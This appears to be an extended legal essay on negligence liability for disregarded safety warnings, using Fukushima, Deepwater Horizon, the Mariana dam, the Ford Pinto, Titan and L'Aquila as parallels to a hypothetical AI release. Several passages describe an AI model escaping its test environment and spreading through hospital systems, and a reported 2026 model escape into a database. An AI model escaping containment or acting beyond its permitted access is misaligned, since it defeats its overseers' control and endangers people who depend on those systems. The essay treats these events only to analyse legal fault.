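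That argument can justify too much, however. If every alarming estimate were given a 4 per cent weight merely because someone had made it, a company with fifty alarmed employees and fifty different $200 million remedies would have to spend $10 billion. An estimate needs support to deserve that weight, such as test results, a good forecasting record or agreement among people who worked separately. Jurors would judge that support only after the disaster, when hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known event as more predictable than it was, makes them more likely to find a pessimistic estimate credible.

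A different objection to putting a price on lives is that the developer keeps the $300 million while the patients, who never agreed to the exchange, bear the danger. Richard Wright (2008), in *The refreshing SCC*, a message to an email list for legal scholars, reads *Bolton* and the second *Wagon Mound* case as rejecting such exchanges. On this reading, exposing other people to a substantial risk is negligent however much it would cost to avoid, unless benefits to those same people justify it. Cost matters only for risks that are real but smaller. Lord Reid's opinion in *Bolton* supports this reading, since he said that a club that could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all.

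The hospital case could come out differently under the two approaches. Under the Hand formula, applied to the four hundred deaths alone, the chief executive is not negligent. On Wright's reading, jurors would ignore the $300 million and ask only whether a 2 per cent chance of hundreds of deaths was substantial and whether the patients themselves had gained enough from the early release. American courts have cited Hand far more than Reid, but American jurors unfamiliar with both might well follow the reasoning in Reid.

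### This accident or this kind of accident

The case may well depend on which description of the accident the court accepts, because any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that a customer's billing job, on that particular day, would lead the model to write a program that spread through hospitals in eleven states. The families would describe the same event as a containment failure that disabled hospital computers, which is almost exactly the event predicted in the memo.

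Two British decisions from 1963 show how much room judges have in deciding which harms count as foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, post office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and the vapour exploded and burned him severely. The defence said that nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords held the post office liable, because a child might foreseeably burn himself on a lamp, and the boy's injuries were burns. In *Doughty v Turner*, a worker knocked a cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but the heat changed the cover chemically, and a minute or two later the vat erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal held that his employer was not liable.

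Lawyers for both the boy and the factory worker could say that their client had been burned by something everyone knew to be hot. The boy won and the worker lost because judges described the danger as burning in the first case and splashing in the second. The Restatement's test leaves similar room for judgment, since someone has to decide how broadly to state the risks that made the conduct careless.

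Loss of control, one of the two AI disasters that worry developers most, happens when an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot stop it in time.

| Description of the harm | AI-assisted bioweapon | Loss of control | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chain of events | This user got round these safeguards and released this pathogen in this city | A billing job led the model to write a program that spread through hospitals | Not foreseeable |
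| Type of harm | A malicious user gets a model's help to make a pathogen that kills many people | A model escapes its limits and disables systems on which lives depend | Foreseeable, at least to a company that has tested for it or received a warning |
| Any harm at all | AI contributes to a catastrophe | AI contributes to a catastrophe | Foreseeable, but no particular precaution follows |

The middle description is the natural one for bioweapons. Developers test whether their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with such weapons among the causes of catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyers would therefore argue instead about the quality of its safeguards and about causation.

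How broadly a court defines the type of harm could still matter. Suppose a student who meant no harm followed the model's laboratory advice and accidentally infected a city. The developer would compare this to the broken toe, because its tests and safeguards were about terrorists. The families would say the danger was a deadly pathogen getting loose with the model's help, whatever the user intended. The families have the better argument if the safeguard the developer carelessly left out, such as a refusal to explain a dangerous procedure, would have stopped the student as well as the terrorist. Their argument is much weaker if the missing safeguard was a check for signs of malice, which the student would have passed.

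Loss of control is harder to describe because a system can go wrong in so many ways. Lior has argued that alignment failures, in which a system pursues something other than what its makers intended, are foreseeable as a class even when no single failure is. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes the idea seriously but thinks it shows only that somebody owed a duty of care, not how to divide the blame between a developer and a user when an AI agent has chosen its own steps. In the hospital case there is little blame to divide, since the customer asked only for help with billing. There would be more if the customer had told the agent to get into other companies' systems by any means.

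A more basic problem with such a general description is that it would make every AI accident foreseeable, so the test would not help a court. Like an overly general warning, it also would not suggest any particular precaution. Lawyers for the victims therefore have to choose a description broad enough to include what happened and narrow enough to suggest something the company should have done. "The model might get out of its test environment and damage other people's computers" is broad enough, and it suggests containment as the precaution.

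Past incidents help to justify a description like that one. In the second *Wagon Mound* case it mattered that oil had caught fire on water before, and since an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026, no frontier AI developer can plausibly call an escape fanciful. But nobody died when that model broke into a database, and a defendant would say that data theft and patient deaths are different kinds of harm. Victims generally have to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its full extent, so the families would argue that the deaths were a worse instance of the same failure. A judge could reasonably disagree, just as the judge in the Nebraska school case at first thought that nonviolent crimes gave no warning of an assault. The hospital families don't need to win this argument, because the memo named hospitals and predicted deaths, but victims who could point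 only to the July incident would.

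## Fukushima: one disputed estimate before several courts

The closest known parallel to the hospital memo is a calculation that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received in 2008. Engineers at a subsidiary had calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO's executives sent the question for further study. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site and three reactors melted down. Japanese judges have since disagreed about how the executives should have responded to the estimate.

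### The forecast and the decision to study it

In July 2002 seismologists at the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, on the seabed off the country's north-east coast. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the seismologists estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that a magnitude 8 earthquake with a large tsunami would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years.

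They based the figure on three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. At that rate the expected number in 30 years is 30 × 3/400, or 0.225. If the earthquakes come at random, the chance of at least one is

1 − e<sup>−0.225</sup> ≈ 0.20

For any single stretch about 200 kilometres long, the seismologists' figure was about 6 per cent, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

None of the three earthquakes had struck off Fukushima. The seismologists included that stretch because the plates met in broadly the same way all along the trench, and they offered little other evidence. The Tokyo High Court reviewed the doubts about the assessment in its 2025 judgment, available on the Courts in Japan website. Cabinet Office officials would have preferred not to publish the assessment, and they secured a caution in the preface about errors in the figures. In 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability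 of its forecasts from A to D and gave this one a C, "somewhat low", for both location and probability. Five months before the assessment came out, a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had issued what became the standard method for calculating tsunami heights at nuclear plants. The method did not include such an earthquake off Fukushima, and TEPCO had built its defences according to the method.

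In 2006 the regulator told operators to recheck their plants against new safety guidelines. One of the likely reviewers strongly supported the assessment, so TEPCO's civil engineers expected to have to use it. In January 2008 they commissioned a calculation that assumed the 1896 earthquake had happened off Fukushima, which gave a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

On 10 June 2008 the engineers briefed Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, for more than 90 minutes. The estimated wave height astonished everyone who was hearing it for the first time. Keeping out such a wave would take a wall about 10 metres high on top of the existing ground, or a lower wall with a breakwater out at sea. The lead engineer told Muto that nobody had shown clear grounds for the assessment, but that science could not rule it out and the reviewers would insist on it.

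In July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter, and TEPCO expected the study to take about three years. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed in August. Some people at a neighbouring utility, Japan Atomic Power, asked whether the delay was acceptable, but their company went along with it. In February 2009 a manager told a meeting attended by TEPCO's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and its president, Masataka Shimizu, that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked him why they thought so.

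The earthquake of 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0, far larger than the one in the assessment. Water up to 5.5 metres deep surrounded the main buildings and knocked out the emergency power needed to cool the reactors. More than 160,000 people left their homes.

### Six rulings

The courts considered separately whether the executives had committed a crime, whether the state had to compensate residents for failing to regulate TEPCO, and whether the executives had to compensate TEPCO itself.

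| Ruling | Who had to prove what | View of the estimate | Precaution in question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, criminal, September 2019 | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt: that the executives' carelessness caused deaths and injuries | Not enough to make the tsunami foreseeable | Shutdown until defences were ready | Three executives acquitted |
| Supreme Court, state liability, June 2022 | Residents: that regulation would have prevented the accident | Reasonable; foreseeability left undecided | Sea wall, which would probably have failed | State not liable |
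| Tokyo District Court, shareholder suit, July 2022 | Shareholders: that the executives breached their duty to TEPCO and so caused its losses | Reliable enough to require prompt action | Waterproofing, feasible in about two years | Four executives liable for 13.3 trillion yen |
| Tokyo High Court, criminal, January 2023 | As in 2019 | No "realistic possibility" of such a tsunami | Shutdown | Acquittals upheld |
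| Supreme Court, criminal, March 2025 | As in 2019, with the court reviewing whether the acquittals were unreasonable | Weakly supported and graded unreliable | Shutdown | Acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholder suit, June 2025 | As in July 2022 | Worthy of respect, but not urgent | Shutdown; waterproofing alone rejected | Award cancelled |

### The criminal trial and the missing report

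Public prosecutors declined to charge anyone. A citizens' review panel overruled them, and court-appointed lawyers prosecuted Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto for professional negligence over 44 deaths and 13 injuries. Most of the dead were patients or elderly people who did not survive the evacuation.

The prosecution could not show that a wall or any other defence would have been ready by March 2011, so it argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant until the work was done. This solved the timing problem, because reactors that had been off for months would have been far easier to keep safe without power. But it also made carelessness harder to prove, since the judges had to decide whether the evidence in 2008 was strong enough to require a shutdown.

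The trial judge, Kenichi Nagafuchi, thought that nobody could run a nuclear plant if operators had to prepare for every possible tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. It held that the assessment was too important to ignore but did not show a realistic possibility of water above 10 metres, and that a utility legally required to supply electricity could not close a plant on vague grounds. In *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*, the criminal law scholar 前田 (Maeda, 2023) called the prosecution a borderline case from the start.

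Three Supreme Court justices unanimously upheld the acquittals in March 2025. Katsumata had died the previous October, so the decision covered only Takekuro and Muto. In a separate opinion included in the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), Justice Koichi Kusano agreed that the charge before the court failed, but thought that a different one might have succeeded.

In Kusano's view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre figure to the government promptly. It reported the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami and more than two years and ten months after receiving it. The government could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and TEPCO could not have restarted any that did not comply with the order. If the government had acted promptly, every reactor at risk might have been off by March 2011. Kusano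 conceded that the government might not have acted.

This is the most useful idea in the criminal case for anyone suing over an ignored warning. An executive needs strong evidence to justify closing a power station but very little to justify sending a letter. In the hospital case, the families could argue that the chief executive was careless both in releasing the model and in not telling any hospital about the memo. She could hardly argue that warning the hospitals would have cost $300 million. The families would still have to prove that the hospitals would have acted on a warning.

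### A sea wall of the wrong height

In June 2022, the Supreme Court rejected the residents' claims against the state without deciding whether the government should have foreseen the tsunami. The majority treated the 2008 calculation as reasonable and as allowing for the worst scenario imaginable at the time. They concluded that if the ministry had acted on the calculation, it would have ordered a sea wall to keep out a tsunami of the size calculated.

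Such a wall would probably not have prevented the accident. In the calculation, water came over the south-east side of the site and stood about 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings. The real tsunami also came over the east side, where the calculated wave had stayed below ground level, and the water was twice as deep. The majority saw no sign that engineers before 2011 would have thought a wall insufficient and added waterproofing.

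The vote was three to one, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry body, and the lower courts had been split. Judges have since followed the ruling, including at the Tokyo High Court, which held in January 2024 that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, according to the Ministry of Justice of Japan's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024).

If an AI developer's safety team had predicted a small containment failure and a much larger one followed, the company could likewise argue that measures suited to the small failure would not have stopped the larger one. This argument is strongest when the precaution has a fixed size, like a wall. It is weaker for delaying a release or cutting a model's network access, because the effectiveness of those measures depends much less on predicting the scale of the danger correctly.

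### Thirteen trillion yen

Less than four weeks after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ruled for TEPCO's shareholders, who had sued five former executives on the company's behalf for breaching their duty of care to it. As The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* reports, the judges found that the assessment had considerable scientific reliability because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. They also found that operators had to guard against even a remote chance of a nuclear accident, because an accident could bring about the collapse of the nation.

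The District Court accepted that executives could ask for expert advice, but it found that doing nothing else about the danger while waiting for the answer was extremely irrational. It held that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, as some plants had partly done. Muto had made his decision more than two and a half years before the tsunami, so there was enough time. The presiding judge, Yoshihide Asakura, had been the first judge in any Fukushima case to visit the site.

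Four executives owed TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, about $97 billion at the time. The sum consisted of 7.083 trillion for compensation to victims, 4.623 trillion for decontamination, and 1.615 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. The previous record in a Japanese lawsuit was 59.4 billion yen, according to ABC News' *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022). The four were not expected to be able to pay more than a tiny part.

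The court found that the fifth defendant, Akio Komori, had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010. He paid nothing because an order from him at that point would probably have come too late to prevent the accident. An executive who inherits an ignored warning shortly before a disaster may therefore have a defence that the person who first ignored it does not.

### How the High Court reversed the award

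The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. It first found, in the shareholders' favour, that liability did not require the executives to have foreseen a tsunami as big as the real one, because even a wave slightly above 10 metres could have cut off the power.

The judges then asked how strong the evidence of such a wave had to be. They reasoned that a nuclear accident is so terrible that anyone with good reason to expect one must shut the reactors down rather than keep them running while builders work on the defences. So the evidence had to be good enough to justify a shutdown to everyone it affected, including those who cared more about electricity than about the risk of an accident.

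A shutdown would have been expensive. The calculation also showed water reaching the main buildings at TEPCO's second Fukushima plant, so both plants would have had to close. Together they produced about 23 per cent of the electricity used in TEPCO's area. Fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power and 6.9 to 11.2 yen for oil, coal and gas. TEPCO would have had to raise its prices and explain the shutdown to ministries, local governments and another utility.

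The court found that the assessment did not meet this standard. Besides the C grades, the judges relied on a 2004 survey in which six seismologists put, on average, 60 per cent of their confidence in the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 40 per cent in the view that it would happen only where one had happened before. Neither Fukushima nor neighbouring Ibaraki had used the assessment in its tsunami maps. Nobody at TEPCO, including the engineers who wanted the wall, had felt that such a wave was imminent, and neither had the scholars and regulators they consulted.

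The court also found that the seismologists had shaped the forecast partly as a warning to the public. They disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake had struck, and their chairman remarked that if they counted too few earthquakes, the probability would fall and the warning would lose its force. An AI executive could similarly argue that a safety team's wish for more time had influenced its estimate. The argument is fair when deciding how much weight to give the estimate, but employees who doubt the danger may also be influenced by a wish to launch.

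### Does a greater danger demand more evidence?

Under the High Court's reasoning, a graver possible accident calls for a more drastic precaution, which requires stronger evidence. Oddly, an executive with the same forecast could therefore have a weaker duty to act against a national catastrophe than against a modest flood.

The result of the Hand formula depends heavily on which precaution is considered, as some rough arithmetic for a shutdown shows. The two Fukushima plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so replacing their output would have cost at least 400 billion yen a year in extra fuel. The most pessimistic assumption the assessment allows is a 1 in 500 chance each year of an earthquake off Fukushima that would destroy the plant. With losses of 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss was about 27 billion yen a year, so even that forecast did not justify a shutdown under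 the formula.

The same forecast would have justified spending up to about 270 billion yen on permanent protection that worked for ten years. But a 2004 study for TEPCO had put the chance of water above 10 metres at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year, partly because many earthquakes along the trench would not send a large wave to the plant. With that estimate, the limit would have been just over 1 billion yen. A second study, which reached TEPCO weeks after the disaster, raised the estimate to nearly 1 in 10,000 a year.

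So the case for a shutdown was weak, and the serious question was whether lesser measures were worth taking in the meantime. TEPCO's own staff seem to have thought they were. In a paper for other utilities in the summer of 2008, they proposed carrying out whatever measures were possible before the engineers' society finished its work. Japan Atomic Power used surplus soil to build an embankment at its Tokai plant and fitted watertight doors and shutters there by September 2009.

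The High Court considered waterproofing and rejected it. The judges found that engineers before 2011 relied mainly on keeping water off the site, and would not have trusted watertight doors alone against a tsunami 3 to 5 metres above ground level. They called Japan Atomic Power's doors inadequate and saw no evidence that the company had fitted them out of a sense of imminent danger. These findings give good reason to doubt that partial measures would have saved the plant, but much weaker reason to think that TEPCO was justified in doing nothing while it waited.

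The District Court took the opposite view, that the possible collapse of the country was a reason to act on a remote chance. This is closer to the second *Wagon Mound* case, in which a small risk of fire was enough for liability because the precaution was easy. The weakness of the District Court's view is that a possible national collapse could justify almost any precaution in response to almost any forecast, so the approach depends heavily on the finding that this forecast was a good one.

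### The shareholders' criticism and the court's answer

The shareholders' lawyers argued that a nuclear operator should adopt any forecast with a reasonable scientific basis, even a minority one, unless it could show that the forecast was wrong or that the chance was negligible. Their argument had some support. In December 2008, one of the country's leading seismologists had told TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to disregard the government's assessment.

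The High Court answered that Muto had not disregarded the forecast. He had asked for a check on it because it was six years old and experts disputed it, and no scholar or utility he consulted had objected or suggested closing the plant. The judges also gave little weight to the engineers' plans for a wall, because they thought the engineers had wanted to satisfy the reviewers and had not been convinced by the science.

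That answer gives too much weight to the fact that others were not alarmed. The regulator's lack of alarm proves little, since TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre figure to the government until March 2011. The Society of Civil Engineers and the other utilities were not disinterested either. Employees of power companies and of firms that worked with them held 17 of the 29 seats on the society's tsunami committee, though the High Court found no sign of bias in its discussions. The shareholders' rule is also flawed, because it would let a single credible pessimist impose very costly precautions on an operator.

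Japan's Green party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン) objects in *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025) that the High Court cleared the executives despite recognising the operator's duty to prevent accidents and the executives' great social responsibility. The court explained that Japanese law bases damages on fault, and that the scale of a disaster cannot by itself create fault. Parliament had already dealt with the scale by making nuclear operators, but not their directors, strictly liable to victims. The judges added that directors today must meet a stricter standard, and that after Fukushima a less specific warning should be enough.

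Yuichi Kaido, one of the shareholders' lawyers, had earlier pointed to a different kind of inconsistency. His presentation *原発をめぐる裁判の現状と函館市大間原発差し止め訴訟の課題* (海渡 [Kaido], 2022) listed seven civil rulings from 2017 to 2021 that found TEPCO seriously at fault on the evidence used in the criminal trial. Those rulings concerned the company, and only the criminal trial and the shareholder suit could hold the executives personally responsible.

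The plaintiffs said they would appeal, according to an Associated Press report on MarketBeat. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the shareholder case by December 2026. It made eight High Court judgments final in January 2026, but those came from suits by evacuees, according to *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a list from Japan's science ministry (MEXT).

### What an American court could take from Japan

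Japanese judgments do not bind American courts, and the High Court's reasoning would be hard to apply in the United States for several reasons. The most important is that juries there usually decide what was foreseeable. Since one panel of experienced judges in Tokyo found this tsunami foreseeable and another did not, an American judge with similar evidence would probably have to let jurors decide.

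The District Court also used a different standard of proof. It asked whether there was a "high degree of probability" that proper orders would have prevented the accident, which is less than criminal proof but more than the American "more likely than not". American plaintiffs also have better access to evidence, because Japan has no equivalent of discovery, in which each side must hand over documents. The U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* gives this as the reason shareholders in Japan seldom sue on a company's behalf. The Fukushima plaintiffs could use statements and documents from the criminal case, which most victims would not have.

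Evacuees in Japan did not need to prove that anyone was careless. In September 2026, an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people but again cleared the state, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The High Court could refuse to extend fault-based liability partly because victims could already seek compensation without proving fault. The hospital families have no such alternative, so an American court could not reject their claims for that reason.

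The precautions also differ. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, and a shutdown would have taken away power that millions of people were already using. No AI developer has a duty to release a new model, and a four-month delay leaves customers with what they had before. The Japanese reasoning would fit better if the safety team gave its warning after release and wanted to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had come to depend on.

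However, shareholders in Japan could sue TEPCO's executives for ordinary carelessness, whereas American law protects directors and officers much more strongly against such suits. The 2022 award is therefore a poor guide to what shareholders of an American company could win. It is more relevant to the hospital families' own negligence claim, where the main issue would be the chief executive's decision to go ahead without any interim precaution.

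## Other disasters in which internal warnings were set aside

The Fukushima courts had to judge a forecast that experts disputed. The warning to BP's managers on the *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, was a failed safety test in April 2010, and a federal judge later ruled that they had been reckless to carry on. Courts and official investigators have also examined dismissed warnings about a Brazilian dam, a small Ford car, a tourist submersible and an Italian earthquake. The five cases involve different countries and kinds of law, but they give some idea of when a court will treat a dismissed warning as fault.

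### Deepwater Horizon: a failed test explained away

BP had finished drilling a well called Macondo and was preparing to leave it. Heavy drilling mud in the well was holding back the oil and gas below. The crew planned to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, which was safe only if the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. To check the seal, they ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well and watching for signs that oil or gas was leaking in.

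According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), the drill pipe showed a pressure of 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), which meant the well was not sealed. A second pipe, the kill line, showed no pressure and no flow for half an hour. BP's two managers on the rig, and the crew from its contractor Transocean, attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect", and BP declared the test a success. No witness at the trial had ever heard of a test being passed because of such an effect. When one of the managers explained the theory by email five days after the disaster, a BP vice president replied with more than 500 question marks.

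About an hour after the test, the other manager, Don Vidrine, phoned Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other. Vidrine said he was satisfied, and Hafle did not pursue the matter, though he could have checked the readings on his own computer. When the call ended at 9:02 p.m., the crew still had 36 minutes to seal the well before gas rose past the emergency valves on the seabed. At 9:14 Vidrine ordered the crew to continue replacing the mud. The first explosion came at 9:49. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

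Judge Carl Barbier, who tried the case without a jury, found both men reckless and BP grossly negligent. The possible harm was enormous, and repeating the test would have been "an extremely light burden". The test was also pass-or-fail, which made an honest mistake less likely. Barbier used the older Restatement definition of recklessness, under which Vidrine could have sincerely believed in the bladder effect and still been reckless.

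The well gave fainter signals that evening too, and Barbier did not treat them all alike:

| Signal | Who could have acted on it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 psi during the test, followed by Hafle's comment | Vidrine and Hafle of BP | Reckless |
| 1,400 psi during the test, without Hafle's comment | Transocean's crew | Negligent |
| Rise of 246 psi while the pumps were off, 9:08 to 9:14 | Transocean's crew and a Halliburton employee monitoring the well | Negligent |
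| Rise of 100 psi while the pumps were running, 9:01 to 9:08 | The same people | No fault |

Barbier excused the people who missed the smallest rise. He reasoned that investigators know that explosions followed and have "the luxury of time", while the people on the rig were watching figures scroll across a screen.

He assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton, the cement contractor. An important reason BP's share was larger than Transocean's was that Transocean's drill crew never heard what Hafle had said. Similarly, if our AI developer tried to share the blame with hospitals that had neglected their backups, the families would answer that only the developer had seen the memo.

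BP had also skipped a check on the cement and pumped leftover sealing material into the well, both to save money. A contractor's employee had pointed out that the material might plug small openings, and it probably blocked the kill line and caused the false zero. Barbier thought some of BP's earlier decisions might have been reasonable on their own, but that the risks they added should have made BP more careful about the test. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that cut its testing short would have less excuse for dismissing the results it did get.

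Barbier thought the conduct bad enough for punitive damages but could not award them against BP. In maritime cases, the appeals court above him generally allows punitive damages against a company only if an official who makes company policy took part in the conduct or approved it, and neither Vidrine nor Hafle was such an official. He saw little sense in the distinction, since misreading the pressure test is presumably just as dangerous whoever does it. Our chief executive makes policy, so her company could not use this defence. But the rule gives top managers a reason to leave warnings with the people below them.

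BP's investigators stated in their accident report that they had found no evidence that the managers had consulted anyone outside their team about the pressure. But their notes recorded the call to Hafle, and Barbier inferred that they had left it out of the report to avoid further blame. He refused to amend his findings or hold a new trial (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015). BP had already pleaded guilty to crimes and admitted that its negligence was a cause of the eleven deaths. Prosecutors charged both rig managers with manslaughter but later dropped the charges. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted his colleague of the same offence.

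### The Mariana dam: an analysis nobody wrote

The Fundão dam, near the Brazilian town of Mariana, held back tailings, the wet waste left over from processing iron ore. It collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing 19 people, destroying a village and polluting a river all the way to the Atlantic. The mining companies BHP and Vale each owned half of Samarco, the company that ran the dam, and they had no single failed test to explain away.

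More than 600,000 claimants sued BHP in London, where it was listed on the stock market. They accused BHP of disregarding advice and warnings about the risk of collapse, according to the High Court's judgment in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* (2025). BHP answered that it had met the expected standard of conduct and could rely on reports from the time, which in its view showed no significant risk.

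Mrs Justice O'Farrell ruled for the claimants in November 2025 and found that the collapse had been foreseeable. The tailings were saturated and "contractive", meaning that the loosely packed grains squeeze together when disturbed, raise the pressure of the water between them and can suddenly flow like a liquid. There had been many incidents of seepage and cracking, and Samarco had moved the crest of the dam back so that it could keep building upwards. O'Farrell called it "imprudent" to go on raising the dam without a proper written stability analysis, as quoted in the Law Gazette. She thought it "inconceivable" that anyone would have decided to continue if there had been one.

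O'Farrell's reasoning would help victims who have no memo and must prove what proper testing would have found. She filled a similar gap by using the engineering evidence to work out why the dam failed and what an analysis would have led the company to do. Victims could make the same argument against a developer that released a model without finding out why it had repeatedly slipped out of test environments. Their case would be harder to prove, because experts can usually reconstruct the failure of a dam more easily than the behaviour of a model.

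The ruling's weight outside Brazil is limited. The High Court's *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026) explains that O'Farrell had already held BHP strictly liable as a polluter, so fault was only an alternative basis for liability. She rejected a third claim, that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* stresses that she was applying Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. The defendants were companies, so she did not have to decide whether any executive was liable.

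BHP has run out of ordinary ways to challenge the ruling. O'Farrell refused permission to appeal in January 2026, and the Court of Appeal refused on 6 May, according to Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026). *BHP loses bid to appeal Brazil dam disaster ruling* reports that Lord Justice Fraser did not accept that any of BHP's grounds on liability were "reasonably defensible". The trial to set damages is due in April 2027, more than eleven years after the collapse. Rose (2026), in *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal*, describes a dispute over which law firm represents the claimants.

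### The Ford Pinto: the wrong memo

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The $125 million award became famous, but the trial judge cut it to $3.5 million and the appeal court upheld the lower amount, according to Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010).

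Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) had told readers that Ford waited eight years to make the car safer because an internal "cost-benefit analysis", which put a price on human life, showed that the changes would not be profitable. Ford did write a memo of that kind. It valued the benefits of a safety measure like this:

| Harm avoided | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
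| Serious burns | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |

The benefits came to about $49.5 million. At $11 each for 12.5 million vehicles, the measure would have cost $137.5 million.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the memo for federal regulators who were considering a new rule, and the regulators had supplied the value for a death. The figures covered rollover fires in all American cars and light trucks, not rear-end collisions in Pintos. They counted losses to society, not what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. The memo dated from 1973, after the Pinto had gone on sale, so it could not explain the original design.

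The appeal court relied on other evidence. In Ford's own crash tests, a moving barrier had punctured the fuel tanks of prototypes at 21 miles per hour. Improvements costing a total of $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at much higher speeds. A Ford document had also recommended delaying one fix for the tank until 1976 to save $20.9 million. Schwartz's correction therefore does not remove the basis for the court's conclusion that Ford had weighed lives against profits.

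An AI developer could therefore explain to regulators why a proposed rule would cost more than it saved without admitting fault. A memo recommending that the company postpone a particular safeguard to protect sales would be much more legally damaging, though even that may not be enough for a criminal conviction. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a different Pinto crash.

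### The Titan submersible: an objector and a letter

In 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations at OceanGate, wrote a report objecting to the safety of *Titan*, the submersible in which the company planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. He wanted proper testing of the carbon-fibre hull. He also complained that the maker had certified the window only to a depth of 1,300 metres, about a third of the depth of the wreck. OceanGate fired him. The same year, more than three dozen people from the submersible industry signed a letter addressed to OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, warning that the company's experimental approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic.

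Rush continued, and in June 2023 *Titan* imploded on its way to the wreck, killing him and four others. The US Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) summarises the investigation's report, which has more than 300 pages and makes 17 safety recommendations. According to PortNews, the investigators found that the deaths were preventable, and that OceanGate had suppressed safety concerns and had not investigated structural anomalies from earlier dives. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) adds that Rush had received repeated warnings.

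Lochridge's warning was more useful than the letter because he named parts of the vessel and a test for the hull. But the letter came from people independent of OceanGate, which would make it harder to dismiss Lochridge as one difficult employee. Rush's failure to investigate the anomalies is probably worse than his disregard of either warning, because by then he had data from the hull itself.

The Coast Guard's findings do not make anyone liable for damages, and Rush, the person most responsible, died and cannot be tried. The family of one victim, the French diver Paul-Henri Nargeolet, sued in 2024 for more than $50 million. OceanGate had its passengers sign waivers, so the outcome may depend on whether its conduct amounted to gross negligence.

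### L'Aquila: reassurance before an earthquake

Small tremors shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months in early 2009. On 31 March an official commission of experts met there to assess the danger. According to Science Chronicle (2016), the scientists raised the possibility of a major earthquake but never presented it as certain. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national Civil Protection agency, told the public there was no danger. An earthquake killed 309 people six days after the meeting. Prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's reassurance had persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

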